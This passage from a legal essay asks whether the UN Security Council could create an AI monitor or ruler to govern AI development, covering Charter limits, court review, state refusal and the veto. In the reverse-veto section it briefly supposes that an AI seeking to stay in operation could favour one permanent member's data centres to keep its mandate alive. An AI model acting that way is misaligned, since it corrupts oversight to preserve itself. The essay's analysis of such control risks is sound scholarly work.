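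The General Assembly has treated weapons and civil uses differently. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more talks on autonomous weapons. Its March 2024 resolution on civilian AI, adopted without a vote, encourages human oversight of automated decisions, such as review, redress and, where appropriate, a human alternative. States would hardly have asked for a way to review automated decisions if they thought the law already prohibited such decisions. Neither resolution binds states, though such resolutions can be evidence of customary international law.

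The UN's own ethical principles for AI, which the heads of its agencies endorsed in 2022, come closest to a prohibition. Under them, the UN system must not cede to AI life-and-death decisions or any others that affect people's fundamental rights. An order that closed hospital databases in Chile could easily be such a decision. But the principles are internal policy, and the Council could depart from them when it set up its own organ.

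Human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an emerging legal rule. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for it in November 2024, and no government openly defends letting a machine decide to launch. For other uses of force, many states want a binding rule, but Guterres told the Council that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, so practice is partly moving away from human control. In civil government, human control is still only a policy, and many states already let computers assess taxes and issue traffic fines.

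These declarations therefore do not prohibit a governing AI with peaceful powers, but they could affect how a court interprets the AI's mandate. If a resolution left it unclear whether the AI's decisions were final, judges would have good reason to assume that governments meant to keep human control, because they had promised it so often.

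## The limits on the Council and who can enforce them

The Council has to stay within the Charter, so a resolution could be unlawful even if it put human commissioners in charge of the AI and listed every measure in an annex. Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles, which Articles 1 and 2 set out. No court has annulled a Chapter VII resolution for breaching them. The law on these limits comes from a few advisory opinions, some individual judges' opinions and a good deal of scholarship, nearly all of it about measures much smaller than a governing AI.

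### What the Purposes and Principles rule out

The International Court of Justice (1971) interpreted the Council's powers broadly in an advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was then occupying. It quoted a 1947 statement by the Secretary-General that the Council's powers match its responsibility for peace and are limited only by the purposes and principles in Chapter I of the Charter. Those limits are definite enough for judges to apply. In the same opinion, the Court held that South Africa's racial laws in Namibia were a "flagrant violation" of the purposes and principles, although it was judging a state's conduct and not the Council's.

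Some of the principles restrict the Council less than their wording suggests. Article 2(1) bases the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members, but the Charter gives five of them permanent seats, and sanctions always treat their target worse than other states. A country that lost its chip imports for a year could not object merely because it was treated unequally. It would have a better case if a measure took away its power to make its own laws.

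Article 1 requires "conformity with the principles of justice and international law" in the peaceful settlement of disputes. An earlier part of the same sentence covers "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace, and it does not include that requirement. The Council can therefore probably override ordinary legal rights while it deals with a danger, as it does whenever it orders states to break their trade agreements with a country under sanctions. Critics of the Council still often rely on the words about justice and international law. Middle East Eye reports that the lawyer Ralph Wilde used them against resolution 2803, which set up the Board of Peace for Gaza.

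The UN has not joined the main human-rights treaties, but Article 1(3) of the Charter makes promoting human rights one of its purposes, so the Council can hardly ignore them. It can still restrict particular rights, for instance by freezing a suspect's bank account. An order from the AI to close a laboratory would similarly restrict the owner's property rights. An order to imprison its staff without trial would be much harder to defend.

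Proportionality has the weakest basis in the text of the UN Charter. Article 42 allows "necessary" force, but Article 41 does not use that word for peaceful measures. The Council kept a broad trade embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003, despite reports of widespread malnutrition, and no court found it disproportionate. Public criticism did more than the law to change the Council's approach. The Council set up a programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and it has since preferred sanctions on named people and particular goods.

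The firmest limit is jus cogens, the small group of rules from which no state or treaty may depart. To recognise a rule as jus cogens, the International Law Commission (2022) requires evidence that the international community of states as a whole accepts that it has this status, so a single resolution, judgment or speech is not enough. Under the Commission's conclusions, a decision of an international organisation is also not binding to the extent that it conflicts with such a rule. When governments discussed an earlier draft (*Summary record of the 27th meeting*, 2018), one delegation accepted that Council resolutions could not conflict with jus cogens but urged caution about the wording, presumably because it worried that states would use the rule as an excuse to disobey.

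An annex to the International Law Commission's conclusions includes the prohibitions of genocide, torture, slavery and racial discrimination, and the right of self-determination. The Commission describes the annex as a list of norms it has previously called peremptory, so the annex does not offer new proof for each entry. Self-determination is the most important of these norms for a governing AI.

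### Domestic affairs and other treaties

The exception in Article 2(7) allows Chapter VII enforcement in domestic matters because the Council could not otherwise stop a government from preparing for war. Most of that preparation takes place inside the country, in its factories and barracks.

At San Francisco, Australia persuaded the drafters to narrow the exception in Article 2(7), which would otherwise have covered recommendations as well as enforcement measures. An import ban on a country that has exceeded the limit on computing power clearly fits the narrower wording. A worldwide licensing rule for data centres is less obviously an enforcement measure, because it is not directed at anyone who has done wrong. But governments have complied with resolution 1373, which set requirements for their criminal codes, so an objection based on Article 2(7) would probably fail. The exception only removes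 an obstacle, and the Council still needs a source of power elsewhere in the Charter.

Article 103 puts Charter obligations above other international agreements. It does not mention national constitutions or customary international law, although many lawyers extend it to custom. It also cannot make an invalid resolution binding, because an invalid resolution creates no obligation that could take priority.

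Jus cogens ranks above all treaties, including the Charter, so Article 103 cannot help a resolution that conflicts with it. Elihu Lauterpacht explained this in his *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht* (1993), which he wrote as the judge Bosnia had appointed in its genocide case against Yugoslavia. He thought the opposite view, that the Council could require states to take part in genocide, was obviously unacceptable.

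Article 25 leaves unclear whether states must obey Council decisions that breach the Charter. Members agree to accept and implement "the decisions of the Security Council in accordance with the present Charter". The last six words could describe the decisions, in which case states need only obey lawful ones, or how states must carry out whatever the Council decides. The Namibia opinion supports the first reading, because the Court held that members must comply when the Council adopts a decision "in accordance with the Charter".

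### Whether a ruler would end self-government

The best argument that the Charter forbids a ruler runs as follows:

1. The Council has only the powers that states gave it in the Charter, and must use them in accordance with the Purposes and Principles.
2. Those include the self-determination of peoples, so the Council may not end a people's ability to govern itself.
3. A ruler could take any public decision away from any people, without a time limit, and that people could not take it back by its own votes.
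4. A people in that position no longer governs itself.
5. The Council therefore has no power to create a ruler.

The Security Council's powers have legal limits. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice said that the UN's purposes are broad, but that both those purposes and the UN's powers to pursue them are limited. States keep their freedom of action in matters they have not entrusted to the UN.

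One objection to the second premise is that self-determination mainly prohibits colonial and foreign rule, and does not guarantee every country full control of its own affairs. But the two main human-rights treaties of 1966 give the right to "all peoples", not just colonised ones. A more serious objection is that the Council has suspended self-government before, in Kosovo and East Timor. Southey points out, in the study of the Board of Peace cited earlier, that the East Timorese had already voted for independence. The UN governed them for less than three years and then handed over to an elected government. The Council's resolution on Kosovo also promised self-government. These cases are precedents for suspending self-government temporarily to prepare a people for it, whereas clause (E) lets the AI's mandate continue indefinitely.

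Gaza is the current test of this premise. In a United Nations (2025) statement, Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, invoked Article 24(2) against resolution 2803 and warned that the resolution could entrench outside control. Just Security objects that the resolution lets a foreign-led board make major political and economic decisions without formal Palestinian representation. Southey adds that the resolution makes Palestinian statehood depend on reforms the board will assess, although the International Court of Justice held in 2024 that self-determination could not depend on negotiations with the occupying power.

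Bulchandani (2026), in *Rule of Law or Law of Rule*, sees the same fault in an October 2025 resolution that endorsed Morocco's autonomy plan for Western Sahara. Many lawyers think that self-determination legally limits the Council. Governments have been less consistent, and the Council's members seem willing to test any such limit. Sierra Leone, for example, told the Council that it could not "extinguish, suspend or condition" the right, then voted for resolution 2803 to protect the ceasefire.

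Clause (D) does not restrict the ruler to making rules about AI, so a ruler that can link electricity or unemployment to the danger can make rules about them too. This weakens an objection the sponsors could make to the third premise, that the ruler would have no reason to run schools or set pensions because clause (A) is about AI.

Members of the European Union obey laws that they voted against, yet few people think that Ireland has stopped governing itself. This is the obvious counterexample to the fourth premise, but most peoples would have none of Ireland's protections under a ruler. The Irish approved membership in a referendum, their ministers vote on EU laws, and Ireland could leave, as Britain did in 2020. Even leaving the UN might not free a state from the ruler, because the Charter has no article on withdrawal and clause (C) applies to members and non-members alike.

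The argument therefore works against clauses (D) and (E) as drafted. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice expressed the same idea in his dissent in the Namibia case, writing that the Council was set up "to keep the peace, not to change the world order", a line lawyers still quote. He was objecting to the Council's interference with South Africa's control of Namibia, and the majority rejected his conclusion. But "to change the world order" describes appointing a ruler much better than it described the measures in that case.

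#### The argument from emergency

Defenders of a governing AI can reply that states knew what they were accepting in 1945. After a war that had killed tens of millions, states gave a small Council the power to override treaties, stop trade and intervene in domestic affairs, and let it judge what each danger required. They did not list the dangers because they could not foresee them. Defenders can also argue that if an escaped AI could kill everyone and a governing AI were the only effective defence, prohibiting that defence would not protect self-determination, because no one would be left to exercise it.

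International law makes some allowance for survival. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state may use them in self-defence when its existence is at stake. The Court would probably be even more reluctant to forbid a peaceful measure needed to save every state.

But the reply depends on showing that only a governing AI could prevent the disaster. If inspections and a fixed limit on computing power could prevent it, the Council would not need an AI that can make any rule for anyone. Emergency powers are also normally temporary. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

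The sponsors might answer that this emergency has no end, because people cannot forget how to build AI. That could be true, and an arbitrary expiry date would then be dangerous. But the sponsors would also be asking for a permanent change in how the world is governed, which is what the Charter's amendment procedure is for. The emergency argument could justify a monitor, a strict administrator or perhaps a brief period of rule-making by the AI, but not clause (E).

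### What the International Court of Justice can review

A state that accepted this argument would still need someone to rule on it. Simon Chesterman's report of a 2004 panel on Council legislation lists the available checks, including the Council's own voting rules, the General Assembly's power to censure the Council or withhold money, review by other tribunals and, in the end, refusal by states.

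The Assembly's control of the budget is weaker than it looks. In *Certain Expenses*, the Court held that the Secretary-General can incur obligations on the Council's authority and that the Assembly must then honour them. If the Secretary-General had already signed a five-year contract for the AI's servers, the Assembly could not simply refuse to pay.

Only states can be parties to a lawsuit before the Court, so Chile could not sue the UN there over a mistaken AI order. It might be able to sue Peru for cutting Chile's network links, if both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Peru would cite the resolution in its defense, and the judges would have to consider whether the resolution was valid. The Court has considered closely related questions several times since 1962 but has never decided a case against the Council.

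#### *Certain Expenses*

France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN forces in the Congo, and the Soviet Union also refused to pay for those in the Middle East. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were expenses of the organisation, which members must share. The Court held that they were. It noted that the drafters of the Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court the final word on its meaning, so each organ has to determine its own powers, "in the first place at least".

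Because the Court presumes that UN action is lawful, states are expected to comply with the Council's decisions until someone rebuts that presumption. But the phrase "in the first place at least" suggests that the Council's own view is not final, and the Court did not settle who may overrule the Council.

The Court also distinguished action by the wrong UN organ from action beyond the powers of the UN as a whole. If the wrong organ acted, the UN might still owe the resulting debts. For example, if the Council made a rule that only the Assembly should have proposed, a company that had supplied the AI's servers could still expect payment. A mandate that ended self-government would have a more basic defect, because no UN organ has the power to create it.

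#### Namibia

The General Assembly ended South Africa's right to administer Namibia in 1966, and in 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. The Council then asked the Court what this meant for other states. South Africa argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers.

The International Court of Justice said it had no power of judicial review over UN organs. It still examined the objections to the resolutions, because it could not advise on the resolutions' effects without doing so, and found the resolutions valid. This looks like judicial review, but the Court did not have to decide what would follow if a resolution were invalid.

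In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice held that Article 25 applies to Council decisions outside Chapter VII, so the sponsors of a governing AI could not lose the case merely because they had cited the wrong chapter. The Court also advised states to treat South Africa's official acts in Namibia as invalid, except for records such as births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would hurt the inhabitants. If a governing AI were found unlawful after several years, a court could similarly preserve the safety licences it had issued while cancelling its penalties.

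#### Lockerbie

On 3 March 1992 Libya sued Britain and the United States, which wanted it to surrender two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Libya claimed that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft entitled it to try its own nationals. It asked the Court to order the two countries not to coerce it while the case continued. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later, before the judges had ruled, the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply and imposed sanctions.

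The International Court of Justice (1992) refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It held that the duty to obey the Council appeared at first sight to cover resolution 748, and that under Article 103 this duty prevailed over the 1971 treaty. It expressly declined to make a final ruling on the resolution's legal effect.

Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, thought that the Court had quietly assumed a right to review the Council and then ruled in the Council's favour. The order can also be read more cautiously, since the judges said so little about the Council's powers. In 1998 the Court held that it could hear the full case, but the parties dropped it in 2003, after Libya had agreed to compensate the victims' families. After more than eleven years, the Court had still not decided whether the resolution was valid.

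#### The arms embargo on Bosnia

The Council's 1991 arms embargo covered all of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces had access to the Yugoslav army's weapons, while the Bosnian government had far fewer. Bosnia argued that the embargo kept it from resisting genocide. The International Court of Justice avoided this issue in 1993, but Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht addressed it in a separate opinion.

He had no doubt that the Court had some power to review the Council, though it could not substitute its own judgment for the Council's on whether there was a threat to the peace. He thought the Council would never deliberately order a breach of jus cogens, but he worried that a resolution lawful at first might contribute to such a breach by accident. On a strict view, the embargo had become void as applied to Bosnia, and states were free to ignore it. Because parts of that reasoning were debatable, he preferred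 a milder remedy, in which the Court would declare the embargo's validity doubtful and the Council would reconsider it.

Lauterpacht's opinion is not binding, and he accepted that a judge appointed by one party has a special duty to see that its arguments get a proper hearing. But the problem he identified would be more common with a governing AI, because the Council would approve the mandate without having seen the individual orders. Suppose an administrator cuts off a country's data centres during a civil war, as its schedule of penalties requires, and the government then massacres a minority that relied on them to call for help. The order might lose its legal force without affecting the rest of the mandate. But someone would have to notice in time, and the Council did not begin to lift the Bosnian embargo until November 1995, more than two years after Lauterpacht's warning.

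### Courts that review sanctions at home

National and regional courts cannot annul a Council resolution, but they can review what their own governments do to carry it out. Two European cases show how much such review can matter.

In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee on al-Qaeda blacklisted Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without a hearing. The European Union then froze his assets through its own regulation. He challenged the regulation, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled it as it applied to him, because the EU had not told him the case against him or given him a fair chance to answer it. The court reviewed only the European measure and said this did not challenge the authority of the Council's resolution in international law. It left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

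The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court ruled against the EU for a second time. It held that at least one of the reasons had to be specific enough and supported by evidence, and that none met this standard. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012. Pressure from the courts also helped persuade the Security Council to create an ombudsperson in 2009, who takes requests for removal from people on the al-Qaeda list.

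*Al-Dulimi* concerned a 2003 Council resolution that required states to freeze the assets of senior members of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq's reconstruction. The Council's list included Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom it described as a former head of finance for the Iraqi secret services, and a company he managed. Switzerland's highest court refused to examine whether the listings were justified.

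In June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing. The resolution had not clearly excluded review by national courts, so the judges read it as allowing those courts at least to check that a listing was not arbitrary. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Article 103 would have prevailed over the right. If the Council had expressly barred national courts from reviewing the listings, the judges would have had to decide that question.

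If an AI monitor found that a company in Dublin had trained a system above the limit, and the EU revoked the company's licence, an EU court applying *Kadi* would probably want specific allegations and evidence that the company could answer. If the AI produced only a probability, or an explanation that no judge could check, the EU might have nothing to defend the revocation with. It would then have to restore the licence even though the Council's order still bound its member states.

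The sponsors could reduce this risk by adding a sentence to clause (C):

*Nothing in this resolution prevents national or regional courts from reviewing the measures that States take to carry out the body's decisions, or requires any State to violate a peremptory norm of international law;*

That sentence would help people and companies more than states. If an order applied directly to France, a French court could refuse to enforce it but could not release France from its duty under the Charter. The protection would also depend on where a company was based, since courts in many countries would be unable or unwilling to question the AI's findings.

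### Refusal by states

If a resolution exceeds the Charter and no court can annul it, a state may refuse to comply. The legal argument for refusing is that an invalid decision creates no duty under Article 25. But governments under sanctions usually consider them unlawful, and the Council could not function if each state decided for itself whether a resolution was valid. Wang's view that overreaching resolutions stay binding avoids that problem, but it leaves states with no legal way to resist even an extreme abuse of power.

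African states tried collectively refusing to comply with the Council's sanctions on Libya in June 1998. The sanctions had been in force for six years, and Britain and the United States were still insisting on a trial in one of their own countries. The leaders of the Organization of African Unity met in Ouagadougou and adopted a decision, which Libya's ambassador sent to the Council in his *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. Members would immediately ignore the sanctions where they interfered with religious duties, responses to humanitarian emergencies or the organisation's own business. They would stop complying altogether from September if Britain and the United States had not accepted a trial in a neutral country by July.

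Some leaders ignored the flight ban. According to South African History Online, President Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara of Niger flew to Tripoli, while Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, sought the UN's permission before going.

The decision's legal reasons were weak. It cited the rule in Article 27(3) that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting, but that rule covers decisions on peaceful settlement, and the Council had imposed the sanctions under Chapter VII. It also cited the Charter's preference for sending legal disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the Court had held only that it could hear the case and had not endorsed a trial in a neutral country.

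The refusal still seems to have had some effect. In late August 1998, days before the September deadline, Britain and the United States accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, and the Council approved the plan. There were other pressures too, including from victims' families who wanted a trial. In 1999 the Organization of African Unity asked the Council to lift the sanctions permanently, and the Council did so in 2003.

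The African decision was harder to dismiss than one government's refusal because it was public and conditional, and the organisation had more than fifty members. A similar group could publish its objections to a governing AI, keep obeying its rules about dangerous training runs, and reject its rules on unrelated subjects. That would be more responsible than disregarding the whole mandate, and it would give other governments something specific to support.

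An automated administrator could penalize this kind of protest much more heavily. Diplomats on a sanctions committee can see that a mass refusal is political and allow time for negotiations. An AI that applied a fixed schedule might treat fifty refusals as fifty breaches and order fifty import bans the next morning. The resolution would need a provision suspending penalties when a substantial number of states formally challenged the AI's authority.

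Powerful states can also refuse with less risk than weaker ones. After *Certain Expenses*, France and the Soviet Union still declined to pay for the disputed peacekeeping operations. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly, but the Assembly got through most of its 1964 session without formal votes to avoid a confrontation. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. Similarly, a governing AI could probably do little if the United States or China refused to obey it, though other states might isolate a country like Chile if it refused alone.

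An unlawful resolution could remain in force for years. South Africa stayed in Namibia for almost nineteen years after the International Court of Justice advised that its presence was illegal, even though the Council and most governments agreed with the Court. A governing AI would start with the Council's support, and governments would build their inspections and trade rules around the AI's orders. This would make a later finding that the mandate was unlawful harder to put into effect.

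### Asking the Court first

The sponsors could avoid some of this by seeking an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice before the Council voted. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Council or the General Assembly ask the Court about any legal question, and no state has a veto in the Assembly. The Court took about eleven months to give the Namibia opinion, which the Council had requested, and seven months to give *Certain Expenses*. More recent opinions have often taken longer, so a request would be of little use once a dangerous training run was under way.

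States that opposed the project might ask the Court to decline to give an opinion because the subject was too political. The Court rejected that objection in 1962, reasoning that nearly every interpretation of the Charter has some political significance and that only "compelling reasons" should lead it to refuse. The Assembly would make a refusal less likely by attaching a detailed draft resolution, so that the judges would be considering a specific text rather than AI in general.

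The wording of the question would matter a good deal. If the Assembly asked whether the Council may create "a governing AI", the Court might answer that it depends on the mandate. A more useful request would separate the three mandates:

*Would it be in accordance with the Charter for the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, to give an AI system the power:*

*(a) to make binding findings on whether States have complied with existing rules;*

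*(b) to apply measures that the Council has fixed in advance; or*

*(c) to make general rules for all States without a time limit?*

An advisory opinion would not bind the Council, which could adopt the resolution against the judges' advice. But an unfavourable opinion would give states a much stronger reason to refuse than their own lawyers could, and national courts would probably take it into account. A favourable opinion would help the sponsors persuade undecided governments.

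The Court might also fail to give a clear answer. In the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the judges split seven to seven on the hardest point, and the president used his casting vote to adopt a conclusion that left part of the question open. Today's judges could split the same way over an AI ruler but agree that an AI monitor is lawful, which would let the sponsors go ahead with the monitor.

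## The veto: who creates, directs and ends the mandate

Even if the International Court of Justice approved an AI monitor in advance, the Security Council would still have to vote for it, and any of the five permanent members could veto it. Opponents of the Council route can therefore argue that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States would control the governing AI. Their best evidence is clause (E), which keeps the mandate in force "until the Council decides otherwise" and so lets any one permanent member block its end.

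### Counting the votes

A substantive resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so if all five permanent members vote in favour, four of the ten elected members are enough. Seven elected members can defeat the resolution by voting no or abstaining, because that leaves at most eight votes. The sponsors need one more elected vote for each permanent member that abstains. If China and Russia abstained on the model resolution, as they did on the Board of Peace for Gaza, the sponsors would need six elected votes.

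Nine governments could therefore create an AI whose orders bound all 193 UN member states. Elected members can block it only if at least seven of them withhold their votes, and such a group would not last, because half of the elected members leave the Council each year. Seven that opposed the AI in 2028 would all have left by January 2030, while a permanent member could keep vetoing it indefinitely.

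Ending the mandate takes the same votes as creating it, so a deadlock in the Council that would have prevented the AI from taking office would also prevent its removal afterwards.

### Creating the mandate

The Council might be able to create a body with very weak powers even if a permanent member votes against it. In September 1959 Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression, and Western members of the Council proposed a subcommittee to gather information. The Soviet Union voted against it, but the Council's president ruled that the matter was procedural, so the veto did not apply and the proposal passed by ten votes to one. The Soviet Union protested that the great powers had agreed in 1945 that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural. Lawyers call this the double veto, and Köchler, in *The Voting Procedure in the United Nations Security Council*,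 counts it among the abuses of the veto for power politics. Sponsors might get an advisory AI approved as a procedural matter, but not an AI that gives orders.

Permanent members often get what they want by threatening a veto rather than casting one. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted its peacekeepers protected from the International Criminal Court. Twelve days later the Council granted that protection in resolution 1422. In 2005 the Council asked the court to investigate the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan. The United States let the resolution pass after the drafters exempted peacekeepers from most countries that had not joined the court, including the United States.

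In a resolution on a governing AI, the obvious demand would be an exemption for military systems. The Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist its regulation. The exemption might cover any system a state develops for its national defence. A government with large AI companies could then reclassify much of their work as defence work, and the limit on computing power would fall mainly on countries with little prospect of reaching it. The exemption would still look fair, because any state could use it.

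Exempting the five permanent members by name would be more honest, but probably harder to pass. It would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises the same five states as nuclear powers because only they had tested a weapon before 1967. India has long cited this distinction as a reason for not joining.

Exemptions could also undermine the resolution's legal basis. If the Council finds in clause (A) that the most powerful systems threaten the peace, but most of those systems are exempt, the remaining measures have a much weaker connection to the threat.

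### Running the mandate

Clause (C) removes part of the veto. The United States could not veto an order from the AI to close a data centre in Nevada, because the order would need no further vote. To cancel it, the United States would need nine votes and no veto from China or any other permanent member. By accepting the clause, a permanent member would give up a protection it has had since 1945, which is another reason to expect demands for exemptions.

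A permanent member can also veto enforcement of an order. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Article 94 of the Charter lets a state that wins a case ask the Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and that October eleven members voted for a resolution calling for compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The United States could likewise veto sanctions if it or an ally ignored an order from a governing AI. Chile would have the same legal duty to obey, but it has no veto and could not itself block sanctions if it refused.

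A permanent member can also weaken a measure by blocking the people who run it. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, though the sanctions themselves stayed in force, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The narrower clause (C) suggested earlier is exposed to this problem because it relies on the Council to appoint inspectors and approve each new version of the AI. If one permanent member blocked every appointment, nobody could suspend a mistaken order. The clause should provide that the AI's decisions have no effect while the inspectors' posts are empty, even though a permanent member could then paralyse the AI by keeping those posts empty.

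Disagreement among the five permanent members could leave the AI freer, because any of them could veto a change to its mandate and none could change it alone. Suppose the United States wanted to limit the mandate to the largest training runs and China wanted it to cover chip exports as well. Each could veto the other's amendment, and the AI would carry on under its old instructions.

### The reverse veto

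David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this problem the reverse veto in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Unlike an ordinary veto, which stops the Council from acting, a reverse veto stops it from ending or changing something it has already begun.

The sanctions on Iraq are the standard example. The Council imposed them in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after Kuwait had been freed, resolution 687 provided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. That required a Council decision, which the United States or Britain could veto. By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions. In November 1997 President Bill Clinton said that they would be there "until the end of time" or for as long as Saddam Hussein lasted. The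 United States was now waiting for a change of government, although the Council had made disarmament the condition. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, weeks after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam.

The reverse veto has some merit even here. Iraq hid a biological weapons programme until 1995, and a majority tired of the sanctions might have lifted them too early. A monitor that enforced a limit on computing power would face similar impatience, particularly from countries whose companies wanted to exceed the limit. But a member may hold out for reasons other than protecting the measure's purpose. In 2003 France delayed the end of the sanctions on Libya for several weeks while relatives of those killed on the French airliner over Niger negotiated for more compensation.

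With a governing AI, the reverse veto would also create a bad incentive. A company that wanted to keep its contract to run the system, or an AI that aimed to stay in operation, would have to satisfy only one permanent member. Treating one country's data centres leniently could be enough to keep the mandate going.

Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure also set a different voting rule for ending it. But Article 27(3) of the Charter fixes how the Council votes, and the Council cannot amend the Charter by resolution. A drafter can get round this by having the mandate end automatically when a specified event occurs, rather than by a Council decision. For example, the mandate could lapse once a certain number of Council members have written to the Secretary-General to request it. Legally, that is not very different from an end date, which takes effect without a vote and which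 nobody considers unlawful.

### Snapback

The Council included several devices of this kind in resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously in July 2015. The resolution endorsed an agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) contains the text.

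The earlier sanctions resolutions ended when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps. The Council did not have to vote again, so no permanent member could hold up sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 was itself due to end ten years after the agreement's formal adoption, on 18 October 2025. All its provisions would then lapse, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

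The most original device was the "snapback", which worked as follows:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council has thirty days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief in place. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

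Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to restore the sanctions. Under snapback, the Council instead voted on whether to *continue* the relief, so a veto by France, Britain or the United States would bring the sanctions back.

Another paragraph of the resolution describes a process closer to the work of an AI administrator. A commission of the agreement's participants reviewed proposed sales of nuclear goods to Iran, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting them within five working days. Clause (C) would similarly let the AI's orders stand unless the Council cancelled them. But the commission consisted of governments and dealt with one country's nuclear purchases. The resolution also states that the nuclear agreement's provisions set no precedent, and opponents of a governing AI would surely quote that statement.

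#### How states used it

The United States tried first, giving notice in August 2020. It had left the agreement in 2018 but argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disputed its right to give notice, and the Council's president declined to act. Iran's Mission to the UN has since said the Council confirmed that the United States lacked standing. That overstates the outcome, because the Council never voted on the question.

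France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Mishra (2025) lists the nine as Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

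A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. Every member voted as before, and the draft failed. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records. UN officials and most of the Council take the view that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

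According to Security Council Report (2025), Russia, China and Iran argued that the notice was "null and void" because the three European countries had sided with the United States after it left the agreement, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not gone through the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

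The wording favours Britain, because it depends on what the notifying state believes and only "encourages" participants to try the agreement's own procedures first. The other side has a respectable argument from good faith, since the International Court of Justice said in the Namibia opinion that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. No court has ruled on whether that principle applied to the Europeans.

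On 18 October 2025, China, Iran and Russia sent the Secretary-General a joint letter, *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025). According to Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231* (2025), they declared that resolution 2231 had ended that day, and with it the Council's consideration of the subject. Russia and China had therefore rejected the resolution's snapback but accepted its end date.

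#### What happened afterwards

The UN Secretariat put the old sanctions list back on its website, but the bodies that were supposed to apply it hardly worked. In June 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from even discussing the sanctions committee. They lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, because permanent members cannot veto a procedural decision such as adopting an agenda. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* also reports that the United States complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat do the reporting for the time being.

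The snapback had also revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Guterres proposed members, but they were never appointed. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft, supported by eleven members, that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the United States said it would give up on the panel and focus on getting the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list. France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. Associated Press mentioned one possibility, a monitoring team of governments like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

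Snapback thus restored the legal duties despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but it could not supply the people to monitor compliance. Using snapback to end a mandate should be easier, because stopping an institution takes less cooperation than staffing one. But governments might disagree about whether the mandate had ended. Some might keep obeying the AI and punishing countries that did not, while others treated its orders as void.

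Cryptography could reduce that risk. The resolution could make orders valid only if they were signed with a cryptographic key held by the Secretary-General, who would have to destroy the key when the mandate lapsed. Governments could still argue about the law, but nobody could sign new orders.

### A faulty AI with one protector

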